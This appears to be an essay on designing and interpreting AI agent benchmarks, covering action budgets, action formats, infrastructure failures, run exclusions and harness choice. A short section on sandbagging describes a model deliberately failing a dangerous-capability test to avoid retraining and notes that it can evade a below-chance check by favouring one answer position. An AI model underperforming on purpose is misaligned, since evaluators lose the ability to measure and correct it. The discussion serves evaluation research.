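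Five models attempted each task three times, and 99 of the 375 runs failed. The agent used up its budget in 95 of these failures, stopped early in two, and made a wrong decision in two. Those 95 runs ended a median of three actions from success, and 47 of them ended within two actions of it.

Both runs that stopped early were on a freight task that requires at least 20 actions and allows 30. Each agent was one action from success and had four or five left, so the action limit can't explain these two failures, though it may explain many of the other 95.

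### Searching among lookalikes

The program that calculates the minimum has access to the whole task, so an ordinary shortest route might skip the evidence and go straight to the answer, like the reference solution that entered a delivery charge of £4.50 without opening the price list. DetourBench prevents this by requiring the necessary evidence before the final decision. The program still has one advantage over an agent, because it always opens the right record first when several look alike.

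Suppose the shortest solution takes 12 actions, and three of them open a record that the agent can't distinguish from three others. The program opens the right record every time. The agent opens zero to three wrong records before each right one, with an average of 1.5. It therefore needs 16.5 actions on average and 21 at worst. If the limit is 18 actions, or 1.5 times the shortest solution, the agent fails about 16% of the time without making any avoidable mistake, so the task is not solvable in the strict sense. A multiplier of 1.75 would make it solvable by raising the limit to 21.

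Real records usually have titles or dates that help an agent choose, and the results suggest that DetourBench's budgets were large enough for a good searcher. Every task had at least six successes in its 15 runs, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 72 of its 75 runs. The other models' failures are therefore evidence that they search less efficiently, but much weaker evidence that they could not have reached the right decision with a few more actions. In the runs that used up the budget, only 7.6% of actions were invalid or repeated, so most of the extra actions opened valid records that the agent had not seen before. *DetourBench* does not separate reasonable checks of lookalikes from careless exploration.

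A second experiment shows that the length of the shortest solution is a poor measure of how hard a solution is to find. The researchers took 40 problems and deleted from each the sentence that pointed the agent to a view of the records as they stood on a particular date. The view was still available, so the shortest solution didn't change. But the average success rate of four models fell by 41 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85% to 42%. A budget based only on the shortest solution would be the same for both versions.

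### What a larger budget would show

DetourBench did not vary the multiplier, but the residual work puts an upper bound on the gain from a small increase. One action can reduce the residual work by at most one, so if agents behaved the same way up to the old limit, two extra actions could turn at most 47 failed runs into successes. That would raise the overall success rate from 74% to no more than 86%. The actual gain could be smaller, because an agent two actions from success may not know which two to take.

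Running the tasks with multipliers of 2, 3 and 5 would help distinguish slow agents from stuck ones. If a model's success rate kept rising towards 100%, most of its failures at 1.5 would have come from slow searching. If the rate levelled off at 75%, more actions would not help with the remaining tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues did a similar experiment with time limits on Terminal-Bench, extending them to as much as 32 times the original. Few runs still timed out, except with the smallest models, and each model's success rate levelled off below 100%. The remaining failures are better evidence of inability than those at the original limits, but they apply only to the harnesses and settings tested.

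The longer time limits also narrowed the gap between two harnesses. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. Extra time closed most of this gap and reduced the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in the agents' ability was therefore a difference in speed.

When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks with inadequate resources, they allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader had used. This multiplier resembles DetourBench's but applies to the reference solution, which may not be the shortest. It keeps a correct solution from failing because of a small delay, but it doesn't guarantee the agent time to explore. The researchers chose not to tune each budget separately because that would require repeated experiments and more subjective choices. A sensible compromise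 is to set a simple minimum for every task and report how scores change with a larger budget.

A tight budget may still be appropriate. A company that needs an answer within ten minutes has good reason to count a correct answer after an hour as a failure, but that failure does not mean the agent was unable to find the answer.

### Does a maze score measure spatial ability?

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the action format in VeriWorld's mazes, some of which have formal proofs that a route exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the same 30 mazes in two formats. It could make only one move per call in the first and was asked for three to six in the second. In both, it received the current view and a log of its positions, and it could make 125, 170 or 210 moves in total, depending on maze size.

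Pass@1, the share of mazes solved in one attempt, rose from 0.57 (17 mazes) when the model had to send moves one at a time to 0.93 (28 mazes) when it could send several at once. The model solved 12 mazes only with several moves at once and one maze only with single moves.

The model found its way through most of the other mazes using the same kinds of information and no more moves, so the score of 0.57 isn't a limit on its spatial ability. It may have scored lower here because moving one step at a time requires it to keep to a plan across many calls. The four models in the experiment averaged about 120 calls per maze when they made one move per call and 19 when they made several. But the format also changed how often a model saw the maze, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

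The move limits may also have favoured sending several moves per call, because Zheng and colleagues set them using earlier successful runs in that format. Across the four models, runs with single moves averaged 120 moves, compared with 101 for the other format. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would show whether agents using single moves were unable to find the exit or only needed more moves.

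GPT-4.1 had a simpler problem with formatting its commands. In a version of the mazes with distance readings, it passed 33% of its 30 runs when it sent one move at a time. The harness ended 17 of those runs because the model left out a required field. When the researchers reran the test with software that could interpret these commands, the model passed 67%. With the same software, it passed 77% when it sent several moves at a time, and the difference between the two formats was no longer statistically significant.

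Sending several moves at once is not always better. In a curved tunnel, three models passed 18% of runs when they sent several moves at once and 29% when they sent single moves. They passed 77% when they chose a direction and then moved forward on each turn, with the same limit of 80 moves. A long plan works well in a straight corridor, but in a curve the agent needs to correct its course, so designers can't solve the problem by adopting one action format for every task.

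### Failures of the infrastructure

An agent also depends on computers, networks and model providers, any of which can fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processing power, and the most generous had no cap. Between these two settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

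Removing errors explains only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% but hardly affected the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond triple the allowance, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models installed a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the necessary mathematics themselves, which needed much less memory.

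It is hard to say whether running out of memory is the agent's fault. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, counts it as the agent's failure. This is reasonable when the agent can find out the limit and choose a method that uses less memory, but less so when a brief spike ends a run that another provider would have allowed to continue. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed memory allowance and a higher cut-off, so that brief spikes don't end the run but the limit still constrains the agent.

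For clearer faults, evaluators usually check whether a run was valid before judging whether it succeeded. In their clinic-booking tasks, Kadu and colleagues do not grade a run in which the session never moved, but they count a valid run that used up its budget as a failure.

### When exclusions hide genuine failures

The same rule also lets designers excuse failures that are the agent's fault. Suppose that of 100 runs, 60 pass, 20 fail and 20 are invalid. Leaving out the invalid runs gives a score of 75%. If those runs had been valid, the score could have been from 60% to 80%. The best estimate within that range depends on why they were invalid. A network failure may affect all tasks equally, but crashes tend to affect long runs more, and long runs are more common on hard tasks. Excluding crashed runs could then make an agent look better than it is.

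Retries create a similar problem. If an agent passes half of its attempts and gets one retry after a failure, it will pass 75% of the time. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) therefore retries only infrastructure failures and reports scores with and without those retries.

Designers can limit their own discretion by writing the rules for invalid runs before they see any results, as *ETA* (2026) requires for tests of agents in physical or simulated surroundings. Its list of invalid runs includes those with the wrong task, an unavailable service or missing records. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks and other infrastructure, lets designers retry a set-up failure without scoring it if it happens before the agent starts work. After that, every attempt counts. If an agent cuts off a server it needs, the grader scores the damage, so the agent can't get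 another attempt by breaking its environment.

Designers should also report how many runs they left out. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 runs received a score, so the missing 11 could hardly affect the overall result. When comparing harnesses, it also counts every unscored run as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* reports 341 unscored runs alongside 768 scored ones for its eight main agents. Its designers filled each gap with a new or continued run and did not look at scores when choosing which runs to include. This is much better than dropping the gaps, though the procedure matters more when there are so many interruptions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that when infrastructure faults remove many runs, the remaining ones may no longer represent the attempts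 that the designers planned.

A fault during a failed run also may not have caused the failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that agents met an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Agents can often work around such obstacles, so excluding all of these failures would excuse agents for some they could have avoided. To find the cause, an evaluator can repair the fault and rerun the task several times, because chance alone can change the outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used.

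### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as deliberately suppressing a demonstrated capability during an evaluation. For example, to avoid being retrained, a model might give wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities. Proving that a task can be solved cannot rule out sandbagging, because the proof is about the task and not the model's intentions.

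Sandbagging is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, evaluators must compare a model's performance with a capability they may not know. On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance is suspicious, since a model needs to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. But a model can also underperform without scoring below chance, for example by favouring one answer position. Most agent tasks don't allow this check, because even random behaviour scores close to zero. The same model's success on an equivalent task would be better evidence that it could have passed.

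### One harness or the best harness?

Evaluators disagree about how to choose a harness when it can affect the result this much. Some want every model to use the same one, so that differences in score come from the models. Others want each model to use the harness that suits it best, so that a failure is better evidence of what the model cannot do.

Kapoor and colleagues give a practical reason to standardise harnesses. Of the nine benchmarks they chose, they found only two on which earlier work had tested four or more of the models they wanted to compare with the same harness. On the other seven, a reader could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for software repair and 34% with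 a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%.

Other studies find much smaller harness effects. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of average effects across models was 5.2 times as large as the range across harnesses. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that each harness changed the average score by less than one point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points.

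These findings are compatible, because averages can hide large effects in opposite directions. If a harness adds ten points to one model's score and takes ten from another's, its average effect is zero. In Kapoor and colleagues' test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI's models with another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) likewise found that no harness led consistently and that the direction of the effect depended on the model. Testing every model with the same harness therefore doesn't give them an equal chance to show their ability.

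| Approach | Question it answers | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same harness for every model | Which model does best under these conditions? | The model did not succeed with this harness |
| The best available harness for each model | Can the model do the task with suitable support? | The model did not succeed even with the best support tested |
| The harness that users will have | Will the product do the task? | The product did not succeed, whichever part was responsible |

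*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators who want to judge the models themselves test them with several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. For evaluators judging a finished product, it treats the harness as part of what they are measuring. How many harnesses an evaluator needs depends on the benchmark. Model rankings were much more consistent across harnesses on a test of reproducing scientific results than on a test of web browsing, although the browsing estimate was very uncertain.

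Choosing the best harness for each model has its own difficulties. Developers may put more work into one combination of model and harness than another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Epoch AI notes that measuring the most advanced abilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, but that they make results harder to reproduce.

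The evaluator can also mistake luck for a good match. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks with any of seven harnesses. On average, the best of its seven scores will still be about 57%. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models with seven harnesses, deals with this by choosing harnesses on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another.

Recording how each run ended also helps. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent finishes normally and leaves a result that the grader can read, whether or not the result is correct. Some combinations of model and harness finish cleanly but solve few tasks, while others solve tasks despite frequent crashes. If a model often fails to finish with one harness but finishes reliably with another, the evaluator has reason to suspect the combination before blaming the model.

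Results from one standard harness are not enough to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because a user could choose a better one. Even if the model fails with every available harness, it might succeed with a new one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed one *ARC-AGI-3* game completely until it had software built for such games. That software may have done some of the work, but anyone who had it could have used it with the model.
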